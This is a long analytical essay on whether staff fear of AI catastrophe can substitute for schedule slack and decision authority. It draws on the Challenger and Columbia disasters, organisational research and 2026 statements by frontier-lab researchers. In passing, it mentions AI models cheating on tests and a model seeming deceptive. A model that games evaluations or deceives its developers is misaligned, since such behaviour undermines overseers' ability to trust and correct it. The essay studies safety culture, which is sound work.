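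Roberts acknowledges that most of this research starts by picking organisations that are already reliable, or ought to be. Researchers who study only successes cannot tell how many equally committed organisations had accidents. The original three organisations also took many years to become so reliable, and a young company has not had that long.

Aircraft carrier crews also get far more practice than AI developers. On a busy flying day, sailors may set the arresting engines, which stop landing aircraft, 600 to 1,000 times, and they soon find out whether an aircraft stopped safely. An AI company trains a new kind of system every few months and gets far less of this feedback, even if fear makes its staff very careful.

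### Hurry and the Good Samaritan

Observations of carrier crews cannot separate the effect of belief from that of time, because the crews had both. Darley and Batson (1973) varied the two separately in a psychology experiment reported in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*. They asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to prepare a short talk and walk to another building to record it. Some had to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help an injured stranger after two religious officials have walked past. The others had to speak about jobs for seminary graduates.

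An assistant told some students they were already late, some to go straight over, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned. The man was working with the researchers and did not know what each student had been told.

Of the 40 students in the analysis, 16 offered some help. The share was 63% among those with time to spare, 45% among those told to go straight over and 10% among those who were late. Several students on their way to give a talk about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man.

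The parable made a smaller difference. Of the 19 students who had prepared a talk on it, 10 helped (53%), compared with 6 of the other 21 (29%). This difference was not statistically significant, and Darley and Batson concluded that thinking about the parable did not increase helping.

The experiment had too few students to show that preparing the parable had no effect on helping. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald argued in 1975, in *Does the Good Samaritan Parable Increase Helping?*, that the data favoured the view that the parable did increase helping. *Good Samaritans in experiments*, a much later and angrier critique, makes a similar point from the published numbers. Students who had prepared the parable were about 1.8 times as likely to help, but the experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size.

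It would also be too confident to conclude that the parable made students more likely to help. If it had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about one time in nine. The students with the parable were also in slightly less of a hurry on average, which would account for about 5 of the 24 percentage points between the groups. The parable probably helped somewhat, but this is far from certain.

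The more useful question here is whether the parable helped students who were in a hurry. Darley and Batson also scored each student's help from 0, for failing to notice that the man might need it, to 5, for refusing to leave him or insisting on taking him somewhere else. The averages were:

| | Time to spare | Told to go straight over | Already late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk on the Good Samaritan | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
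| Talk on jobs | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Difference | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Students thinking about the parable of the Good Samaritan helped much more than those thinking about jobs when they had time to spare, but only a little more when they were late. If this pattern is real, belief and time are complements, meaning that belief has more effect when people have time to act on it. Late students thinking about the parable also helped less than unhurried students thinking about jobs.

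The groups were tiny. The published averages imply that, among students with time to spare, only five had the parable and only three had the jobs talk. A statistical test found no clear sign that the parable's effect depended on hurry. The 10% figure for late students comes from one helper among ten students. *The Good Samaritan Parable Revisited* (2022) found no other field experiment of the same kind, so nobody seems to have checked the pattern on a larger group.

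The students' later accounts may be more informative than the numbers. Almost all of the hurried students recalled the man and agreed, on reflection, that he might have needed help, but many had not realised this as they walked past him. Hurry seems to have interfered with their attention, which weakens the idea that conviction makes up for scarce time and resources by directing attention. An engineer rushing to finish a release might likewise see an odd result and only realise a week later what it meant.

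Other students seemed to decide not to stop, and they looked anxious when they arrived. Darley and Batson point out that these students were hurrying because the experimenter was relying on them. They were torn between helping the person they passed and keeping their earlier commitment to the experimenter. AI engineers face much the same conflict when colleagues are waiting for their work, and the engineers may care a great deal about both the colleagues and the risk.

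A few minutes with a parable is a weak stand-in for a belief that shapes a career. The researchers had measured the students' religious outlook beforehand, including whether they valued religion for its own sake or for what it could bring them. None of these measures predicted who would stop. They come slightly closer to testing deep conviction, but everyone in the study had chosen to attend a seminary, so it cannot show how the students compare with people who have no religious commitment.

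### Washing hands at the end of a shift

Hengchen Dai and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Time at Work and Time Off From Work on Rule Compliance*, studied how often 4,157 caregivers in 35 hospitals washed their hands when they were supposed to. Over a typical 12-hour shift, the rate fell by an average of 8.7 percentage points. The drop was larger when the work was more intense, and the rate was higher after longer breaks between shifts.

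Caregivers know that unwashed hands spread infection, and they probably care about their patients almost as much in the evening as in the morning. Their compliance with hand washing still fell over the day, probably because they grew tired. The researchers did not measure how strongly anyone believed in hand washing, so the most convinced caregivers may have kept it up better than the rest. Still, the study suggests that tired workers will skip small precautions they sincerely support.

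A skipped hand wash, like a skipped inspection at a nuclear plant, usually has no visible result. Staff at an AI developer who work late out of conviction could easily do more safety work in total but do the last part of it badly.

### Who gets the extra hours?

Even when extra effort is useful, managers may use it for something other than safety. In *The Call of the Wild*, J. Stuart Bunderson and Jeffery Thompson (2009) interviewed zookeepers and then surveyed nearly a thousand of them. Many felt that caring for animals was their calling. Those with a stronger sense of calling found their work more meaningful and important, felt a stronger moral duty to do it, and were more willing to give up pay, comfort and free time.

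This willingness left them open to exploitation, because a manager who knows that zookeepers will stay for the animals' sake has less reason to pay them properly or hire more of them. But those with a stronger calling also expected more from their zoos and watched managers more closely for signs that they were neglecting the animals. A survey taken at one time cannot show that the calling caused all of this, though the interviews make it plausible.

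The same thing could happen to an AI company's safety staff. Suppose ten engineers each work five unpaid hours a week because they are afraid of what the next model might do. The company gains 50 hours a week for safety. If a manager sees how much the team is getting done and sets an earlier release date to match, the team has to work those extra hours just to keep up, and has less spare time when something goes wrong.

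Conviction makes this easier, because the engineers won't let the safety work fail. It also gives them a reason to object, as the zookeepers did, if they realise that their extra hours are helping the company move faster. Unpaid effort can cover a bad week or two, but a company that depends on it all the time has none left for an emergency.

### Leaders who believe in the risk

A leader who believes in catastrophic AI risk can leave a month free before a release, which an engineer with the same belief cannot do. Some writers in the AI safety community argue that an AI company cannot be reliable enough unless its leaders and best researchers sincerely believe in existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. They add that the company needs several other things as well.

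A company might develop AI in steps, using each system to help make the next one safe. Before every step, somebody has to ask whether the next system is safe to run, and the company has to be willing to stop until it is. Leaders who think the danger is imaginary are unlikely to be willing to stop. Researchers who think so will look for ways around the precautions, or leave and carry on the same work for a rival.

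Leaders who believe in the danger still have to notice when to stop, which is difficult when the signs are subtle and stopping would ruin their plans. They also need to decide what staff will do during a pause. Otherwise, product engineers with nothing to work on will worry about their jobs, and their managers will feel pressure to restart. Somebody has to be in charge of the precautions and have the chief executive's support. Building a safety culture also has to be among the top few things leaders spend their time on, because they will probably drop lower priorities in any busy month.

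This argument comes mostly from experience of running organisations, not from measurements. The claim that belief is not enough fits the research on carriers well, since the Navy had built up training, redundancy and rules about halting operations over many years. The claim that belief is necessary is more doubtful. An outside regulator can force some care on reluctant managers, and the troubled American nuclear plants raised their spending after the regulator put them on its list. But a regulator can only insist on precautions it knows about. If a company's staff are the first to understand a new danger, much will depend on whether its leaders take the danger seriously before anyone makes them.

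Stopping is also harder for these leaders than for a sailor on a flight deck. The sailor halts operations because of something specific, such as a person standing in the wrong place, and everyone can see when the deck is clear again. An AI developer that pauses because a model seems deceptive may not know what evidence would show that it is safe to continue. Finding out could take months of research, which would require people, computing power and money.

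## What happens to conviction that has no authority behind it?

An engineer who is worried about a release but cannot delay it has to persuade somebody who can. If that keeps failing, the engineer may gradually worry less, and a company that hired frightened people but gave them no say could lose their fear without becoming safer.

Saying that conviction "wears away" could mean several things. An engineer might stop believing that the technology is dangerous, or might still believe it but stop telling anyone. A whole team might also believe in the danger, talk about it constantly and still run fewer tests each year. The difference between the first two matters because an engineer who still believes in the danger may speak up again under a new manager.

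NASA provides the best-documented case. It lost two space shuttles, in 1986 and 2003, and both times engineers had worried beforehand about the part that failed.

### The night before Challenger

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, knew that hot gas had leaked past some rings on earlier flights. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, wrote in a 1985 memo reproduced by the Online Ethics Center of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight unless the company dedicated a team to the problem. He was asking for what this report calls slack. From October that year, he and his colleague Arnie Thompson also tried to get data on how well the rings sprang back into shape.

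They still lacked the data on 27 January 1986, the day before Challenger's launch. Forecasters predicted an overnight low of about 18°F (−8°C). The coldest rings on any earlier flight had been 53°F (12°C), and Boisjoly had seen more soot behind them than on a warmer flight. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes the telephone conference that evening.

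Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Bob Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the company's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch and that NASA might have to wait until April. Somebody pointed out that gas had also got past a ring at 75°F. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't.

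Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk in private and took about thirty. Thompson sketched the joint for them, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both men stopped when they saw that they were not persuading anyone. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers then reversed the recommendation. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

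The people with the strongest belief in the danger had no vote. The two most senior officials in the launch chain, who had the final say, never heard about the argument and so had no reason to worry. William Lucas, who ran the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, heard at five in the morning that the matter had been settled. He later testified that he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers were opposed.

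The schedule had left the engineers less than a day to make their case. The burden of proof had also shifted. Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to prove it was ready to fly, but that evening it was trying to prove the opposite. He said, "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." The missing data might have helped. A few months of proper work on the rings in 1985 would probably have strengthened Boisjoly's case more than greater fear would have.

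He still held his belief when he left the meeting "feeling badly defeated", but he had stopped arguing before the half-hour was over. He accepted that managers had the right to decide and saw no point in doing any more.

### The refused images of Columbia

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers made three separate attempts to get the military to photograph the shuttle in orbit so that they could see the damage. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked several colleagues whether anybody had a formal requirement for images. She found none and called off the request without asking the engineers who were analysing the strike. They then learned they would have to show a mandatory need for the images, which was hard to do without seeing the damage.

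Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the analysis, wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible". He mentioned in it the posters around NASA that told staff to say so if something wasn't safe. He showed the email to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to go over his managers' heads. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, and its crew of seven died.

NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. In principle, this was much the same power that the lowest-ranking sailor had on an aircraft carrier's flight deck. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues explain in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* why it works so well there. The sailor can only abort a landing, and aborting is almost always safe and requires little knowledge of what else is going on. Rocha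 had nothing to abort and needed somebody else to spend time and effort getting him information.

The managers also had a deadline. NASA had promised to complete the core of the International Space Station by February 2004, and Leveson and colleagues describe a screensaver issued to shuttle staff that counted down the seconds to that date. Ham had called NASA's reasons for continuing to fly after an earlier loss of foam "lousy". But while the damaged shuttle was still in orbit, she seems to have been thinking mainly about whether those reasons would justify the next launch.

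### Speaking up comes to seem useless

Boisjoly and Rocha both went quiet after managers had turned them down, and people in ordinary offices do the same. In a 2003 study, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% said they had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with their boss. About a quarter said one reason was that speaking up would be futile, and slightly more feared that others would think badly of them. The sample was small, but the answers fit what the nurse in Tucker and Edmondson's study said about nobody bothering to try any more.

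Managers may not notice this happening. Hardy testified that everyone on the Challenger call had been free to object. He may well have been right, but people who are free to object may still believe that it will make no difference.

Speaking up is worthwhile if the chance of changing the decision, multiplied by the harm this would prevent, outweighs the personal consequences for the speaker. Someone who expects a catastrophe should therefore keep objecting even when the odds would deter a colleague with a complaint about the expenses system. But if repeated refusals convince someone that they have no chance of changing the decision, the size of the disaster no longer gives them a reason to speak up.

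### The most worried people leave

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who dislike where an organisation is going can leave or complain. Those who care most about quality are often the first to leave, which deprives the organisation of its best critics. Hirschman had seen this with Nigeria's railways, which lost the customers most likely to insist on better service once those customers could send their goods by lorry. Loyalty helps by keeping such people longer, and their complaints carry more weight if they could credibly leave.

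If worried employees leave at a higher rate than others, the average level of conviction in a company could fall without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that 60 of an AI company's 100 employees are very worried about catastrophe. In one year, 15 of the worried employees and 4 of the others leave, and 6 of the 19 people who replace them are worried. The next staff survey shows that 51% are worried, down from 60%. A manager might wrongly conclude that people had calmed down.

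Hirschman also saw that some harms still affect people after they leave. A customer who gives up on a bad railway escapes its poor service, but a researcher who resigns from an AI developer still lives in the world that the developer may endanger. This is a reason to stay and argue, but it can also become an excuse. Hirschman described officials who stayed in the American government during the Vietnam War despite opposing its policy. The worse the policy became, the more important they thought it was to have somebody sensible inside, while their colleagues got used to hearing their objections and carrying on as before.

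The shuttle accidents are a poor test of what happens when worried staff leave, because Boisjoly and Rocha were both still in their jobs at the time. AI researchers have many more places to go than shuttle engineers did, and some who were worried about safety have resigned from AI developers, so departures probably matter more in the AI industry.

### Exceptions come to look normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Damage to the O-rings surprised engineers when it first appeared. They analysed it, decided that the joint still had enough margin, and flew again. After each successful flight, a little more damage seemed acceptable, a process Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. The engineers followed NASA's procedures throughout.

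The testimony supports much of her account. Mulloy had waived a formal launch constraint six times in a row. Even Boisjoly, who feared losing a shuttle, had been comfortable flying in warm weather with a seal that sometimes let hot gas through, and his chart set out his reasons.

The foam had a similar history. NASA required that the shuttle shed no debris. *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005) states that shuttles had nonetheless suffered more than 15,000 instances of damage, mostly from debris, and that cameras had recorded major losses of foam on at least seven flights before Columbia's last. The same "We've seen this before" reasoning came up in practice exercises after the accident.

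Belief can decay in part, so that people stay as afraid of disaster as ever but fewer things alarm them. Staff at an AI company might fear superhuman AI as much as they did five years ago but barely react when a model cheats on a test, because the last three models did that too.

Giving such people more authority would not necessarily help, because managers with plenty of authority also get used to exceptions. Bringing in someone who had not approved the earlier exceptions would probably help more.

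### Staff learn what managers put first

The psychologist Dov Zohar argues that employees work out how much safety matters by watching what their managers do when it conflicts with speed or cost. He calls their shared impression the safety climate. In a study published in 2000, he measured it in 53 work groups at one manufacturing company. Groups that thought their supervisors took safety more seriously had fewer minor injuries over the next five months. These groups may also have had better supervisors in other ways, so the study does not prove that the climate prevented the injuries.

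In later experiments, Zohar arranged for supervisors to get regular feedback on how often they talked to workers about safety. The supervisors began to do it more, and minor injuries fell. The workers seem unlikely to have become much more afraid of injury in those few weeks. They had learned that their supervisor cared about safety, which was apparently enough to change what they did.

Staff can also learn from managers that safety is a low priority. At a review in 2005, two years after Columbia, a senior manager remarked that items did not have to be certified to fly. Crippen and colleagues were astounded that nobody at the table objected, even though someone more senior was present. A junior engineer in that room would have learned more about NASA's priorities from the silence than from safety posters.

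### Mission drift

An organisation can also move away from its founding purpose while most of its people still believe in it. Alnoor Ebrahim, Julie Battilana and Johanna Mair explain how this happens in *The Governance of Social Enterprises* (2014), which is about organisations that fund a social mission by selling goods or services.

Some of these organisations sell to the people they are trying to help. A lender that makes small loans to the poor, for example, may drift by charging more or by looking for richer borrowers. Others sell to one group to help another. A bakery that employs and trains people who have been out of work for years may drift by attending to its customers and neglecting its trainees.

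Customers can stop buying from the bakery and investors can demand a return, but the trainees have little power over it. Profit is also much easier to measure than whether somebody's life has improved. Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair conclude that a special legal form will not prevent mission drift by itself, and that much depends on whether the board monitors the mission as closely as the finances.

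An AI developer with a safety mission is more like the bakery than the lender. Businesses pay for its models, but its mission is supposed to protect everybody, including people who have never heard of the company. Those people aren't in its meetings, so worried employees are often the closest thing they have to representatives. Without authority, those employees can do little more than complain.

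The comparison is imperfect, because customers also dislike unsafe models and will sometimes pay for safer ones. The theory also doesn't predict how often drift happens. But it explains why sincere belief might not prevent drift. The company needs revenue to pursue its mission, so almost any single compromise can be defended as serving the mission, and staff may not notice how far the company has drifted.

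### A technical authority with its own money

The Columbia board had "no confidence" in operating the shuttle for more than a few years on post-accident vigilance alone, the aviation journalist Graham Warwick reports. It wanted NASA to set up an independent technical authority. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

Under the board's wording, which Spaceflight Now reproduces, only the authority could grant exceptions to technical standards. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, so that a shuttle manager with a deadline could not cut its budget. Under such a rule, Mulloy could not have kept waiving the constraint on his own boosters.

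NASA first gave these powers to individual experts who were paid from a central pool and did not report to project managers. Michael Griffin, who took over the agency in 2005, kept the technical authority separate from project management but ran it through the engineering departments of NASA's research and flight centres, which gave the centres more control. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* presents the later system, which also covers safety and health, as carrying out the board's recommendation.

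The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 2007* (2008) accepted Griffin's version but found its adoption slow and uneven. Staff at one centre understood the new arrangement, while those at another seemed willing but unsure what to do. The panel worried that a change of leadership could halt the work. But it also found that people now welcomed dissent at shuttle meetings and that staff generally seemed able to resist pressure to launch. This was an improvement on 1986 and 2003, though the panel does not show how much of it came from the new authority.

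The period just after the accident had been less encouraging. Crippen and colleagues, seven members of the group that checked NASA's reforms, wrote, "More people were talking, but not many more were listening." People with forceful personalities or senior positions still often settled the important questions.

They also describe how a series of close deadlines left engineers short of time. The shuttle did not fly again for almost two and a half years, but NASA's target date was always within a year, and for the first eight months it was within about seven and a half months. Managers moved the date more than a dozen times. Engineers kept choosing whatever they could finish before the next date, and several said they would have chosen differently if they had known how long they really had. In one case NASA put off installing a heater to prevent ice on the fuel tank, then had to bring the shuttle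 back from the launch pad to fit it. When the shuttle finally flew, in July 2005, its tank lost another large piece of foam, and NASA grounded the fleet again.

NASA had years to work with, had spent at least $1.5 billion and had a workforce with good reason to be afraid, yet its engineers worked as if they had no slack. Someone with the authority to set a realistic date could have given them much of what they needed at little extra cost. In a model of NASA's later moon programme built by Leveson and colleagues, trying to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2%, because of all the rework, and made the design much less safe.

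Schedule pressure returned with Starliner, the Boeing capsule whose thrusters failed on a crewed test flight in 2024. Michigan Public (2026) reported that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, blamed more than 30 launch attempts for "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", and considered the leadership failures more troubling than the hardware failures. Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, saw many of the problems he and his colleagues had found when they studied Columbia. But NASA also made a careful decision, despite the inconvenience and embarrassment, to bring the capsule home empty and leave its two astronauts on the space station until another spacecraft could collect them.

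### Conviction that lasted

The record does not show that powerlessness generally destroys belief. Bob Ebeling, the Thiokol engineer who first called his colleagues together about the cold, said on television ten years later that he should have done more. Crippen and colleagues wrote that after Columbia, much of NASA's workforce understood the need for rigour, and that some people always had. Their belief had apparently survived years under managers who did not share it.

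Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing against the Challenger launch even after his company had approved it. When he told the commission investigating the disaster what had happened, Thiokol moved him out of his job. Members of Congress objected, and the company then put him in charge of redesigning the booster joint. None of the redesigned boosters failed on the shuttle's later flights. McDonald had been convinced of the danger all along, but he didn't have the authority, time and money to fix it until he ran the redesign.

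These examples are biased, because investigators and journalists look for people who gave warnings and still care about them. An engineer who was worried in 1984 but had talked himself out of it by 1985 would have left much less of a record. Working every day on something that seems dangerous and that one cannot change is unpleasant, and one way to feel better is to decide that it isn't so dangerous. Some people at NASA may well have done this.

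Accidents can strengthen conviction, but they also bring other changes. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, NASA built a strong system safety programme. By the time of the Columbia accident, the programme still had its name, but most of its important functions had disappeared or passed to contractors, according to Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld's *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*. Warwick notes that NASA had also cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s. Those cuts could explain the decay in safety practice at least as well as any loss of belief.

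### How to tell which kind of decay has happened

Researchers would have to follow the same employees for several years, including those who leave, and compare what they say in private with what they report and do. Each kind of decay should leave a different pattern:

| What has changed | Worry in anonymous surveys | Warnings in company records | Effect of giving staff more time and authority |
|---|---|---|---|
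| People no longer believe in the danger | The same people become less worried | Fewer | Little extra safety work |
| People believe in it but have gone quiet | The same people stay worried | Fewer | Warnings return |
| People speak up but safety work has shrunk | The same people stay worried | As many, with less follow-up | Safety work recovers, slowly if skills have gone |
| The most worried people have left | The average falls but individuals do not change | Fewer | Little extra until the company hires more worried people |

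The last column is the most informative because it tests what people do when the obstacles are gone. The test would work best if a company gave staff more authority without moving its deadlines, or more time without changing who makes decisions. Companies rarely make these changes separately, and after an accident they tend to change everything at once.

General survey questions about catastrophe would not detect the decay that Vaughan described. A company could show its staff the same ten descriptions of odd model behaviour every year and ask which should delay a release. They might choose seven at first and only four later, even though their fear of catastrophe had stayed the same or risen, as it may be doing among AI staff. They would then have grown used to the danger while still believing in it.

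## Do AI developers' staff fear catastrophe, and does the fear slow them down?

Many people at frontier AI developers sincerely fear a catastrophe, including some of the people in charge. At NASA, by contrast, engineers who feared a disaster needed their managers to stop a launch, and the managers were not worried enough to do it. So far, fear seems to have slowed AI developers very little. One reason is that people who fear AI may also fear that a less careful rival will build it first, which may make them want to hurry.

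### Three Anthropic researchers

In early September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology could kill everyone by 2030. The post had more than 150 million views within days.

Coxon accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. He wrote that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while staff at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly. If he is right, Anthropic's staff have much more conviction than OpenAI's, yet both companies are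 racing. The comparison rests on the impressions of one person who had been at Anthropic for only four months, but it suggests that conviction alone may not slow a company down.

Afterwards, two researchers who still worked at Anthropic agreed with much of what he had said. Evan Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment (getting AI systems to reliably do what people want). He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and was not clearly on track to get one.

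Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and because they fear less responsible competitors. He also thought that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

Marks's remark about seniority matters a lot if it is true. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who feared for Challenger, had no vote on the launch. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A lack of authority therefore cannot fully explain why the company keeps developing AI. Its leaders could delay a model, and they must have reasons for not delaying more.

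Senior people at other companies have said similar things. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* reports that Alex Turner said he had left Google DeepMind in June over concerns like Coxon's. Pachocki's view is consistent with Coxon's description of OpenAI, since a chief scientist can be worried while many of his colleagues are not.

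### How widespread is the fear?

A handful of prominent people could easily be unrepresentative of companies that employ thousands. Nobody seems to have published a survey that asks randomly chosen employees of frontier developers how likely they think a catastrophe is. A larger group, 1,171 employees, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to help develop ways of slowing automated AI development, but a person could sign it without expecting a catastrophe.

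The closest substitute is a set of interviews with 25 AI researchers, which Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) conducted in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier developers and four had previously. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. One of the most common worries was that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it.

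All seven of the current employees said their colleagues regularly discussed the possibility of an AI catastrophe. One was impressed that leaders raised the worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. Another said people at the companies had these discussions even if they did not believe in human-level AI, whereas academics felt they could not talk about it without risking their funding. By Westrum's criteria, this is a good sign about how the companies treat bad news, at least when the news is about the future in general.

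The sample probably over-represents worried people. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only about one in seven agreed to take part. They found ten of the 25 participants through personal recommendations and contacts from an AI safety training programme. Interviewees said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for frontier developers, so some staff at these companies were probably already afraid before they were hired.

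Surveys of AI researchers in general are much larger, but their results depend heavily on the question. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, found in 2022 that the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the group's 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, more than half put the chance at 10% or higher.

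For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 and got a very different impression. Asked to write down the one thing about AI that worried them most, only about 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment or control. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation were all much more common answers. Overall, 87% thought the benefits of AI at least matched the risks.

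Both results can be right, because someone who answers "10%" when asked for the probability of extinction may rarely worry about it. The second question is probably the better guide to behaviour. Hudson argued that people under pressure act on their more deeply held beliefs, and a fear that people report only when prompted is unlikely to be one of them. The first question may also have led people towards alarming answers. Some researchers made that complaint about an earlier AI Impacts survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

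Neither survey provides much evidence about staff at frontier developers. More than three quarters of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Those who worked in firms were more likely than the others to think the public worries too much about AI. But most firms that employ AI researchers are not trying to build superintelligence, and the people who join the few that are may be unusual.

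Fear also seems to be more common among people who know the arguments for catastrophic risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Learning the arguments might make people worried, or worried people might seek them out. Either way, there is probably more fear at a company where colleagues talk about the subject every week.

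Strong fear of catastrophe is probably common among senior and safety staff at Anthropic and present near the top of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It is unknown how widely the engineers who build products or run the computers share it. This matters for safety culture because one of those engineers may well be the first to see an odd test result.

### Is it marketing?

Many readers took Hubinger's post as either a terrible mistake or a clever advertisement, because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market listing that might value it at $2 trillion. Alexander describes three versions of the suspicion that such warnings serve the company. In the first, saying that AI could kill everyone persuades businesses that it is powerful enough to do their paperwork. In the second, talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as plagiarism. In the third, the warnings may lead governments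 to let only a few large companies build the technology.

Coxon's finances weaken the first version. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop*, and said, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He still has a stake in OpenAI, so he could profit if fear raised the value of every AI company. But publicly accusing OpenAI of recklessness would be unlikely to raise its value.

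Alexander's best evidence is that Amodei was discussing the dangers of AI years before Anthropic existed, when he could hardly have been promoting its shares. In October 2013, before OpenAI existed and when he had no job in the technology industry, Amodei took part in a long written-up debate about the danger of superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he described his fear of an arms race in which companies would let safety slide. Alexander adds that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists often called the godfathers of AI, give similar warnings without working for a major AI company. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and says he is not worried.

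This is persuasive evidence that the fear is sincere. Alexander goes too far if he means that marketing plays no part, because a company can sincerely believe something and also notice that saying it helps with recruiting or fundraising. Some of Field and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that frontier developers depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate how capable their systems will become. Employees who hear such claims every day may come to believe them, in which case their fear would be genuine but not very well founded.

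Whether belief in catastrophic AI risk can make up for a lack of time and resources depends mainly on whether staff really hold that belief. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports that dozens of people inside the two companies sounded increasingly frightened in conversations with its reporters over several months. Reporters do not choose their sources at random, but fear expressed in private is harder to explain as advertising than fear expressed in public.

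Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, praises Coxon for giving up his shares but objects that he named no dangerous project, shared no emails and described no occasion on which managers ignored a warning. The criticism is fair, and the lack of detail limits what anyone can learn about Anthropic's safety culture from his resignation. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He was worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

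### Why fear can make a company hurry

If people at an AI company believe that superhuman AI is coming whatever they do, that it might kill everyone, and that their own company is more careful than its rivals, they may conclude that the world will be safer if they build it first. On this view, every week spent on an extra safety test costs money and also adds risk, because it gives a less careful company a better chance of building it first.

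An example with invented numbers shows when this argument works. A lab has a 50% chance of being the first to build superhuman AI. The probability of a good outcome is 0.80 if the lab is first and 0.60 if its rival is. The overall probability of a good outcome is therefore 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.60, or 0.70.

Delaying to do more safety work would raise the lab's own 0.80 to 0.83, but it would also make the lab less likely to be first.

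| Choice | Chance that the lab is first | Good outcome if the lab is first | Good outcome if the rival is first | Overall chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 50% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Delay that costs 5 points | 45% | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.7035 |
| Delay that costs 10 points | 40% | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.692 |

The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the lab's chance of being first by less than about 6.5 percentage points. So two equally frightened people at the same company could disagree about whether to create slack or use up what they have, only because one thinks the rival is closer behind.

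The general level of fear doesn't affect whether the delay is worthwhile. If everyone at the lab became more frightened of all superhuman AI, including their own, 0.80 might fall to 0.60 and 0.60 to 0.40. The overall chance of a good outcome would then drop to 0.50. But if the delay still added 0.03, it would still be worthwhile only if it lowered the lab's chance of being first by less than 6.5 percentage points.

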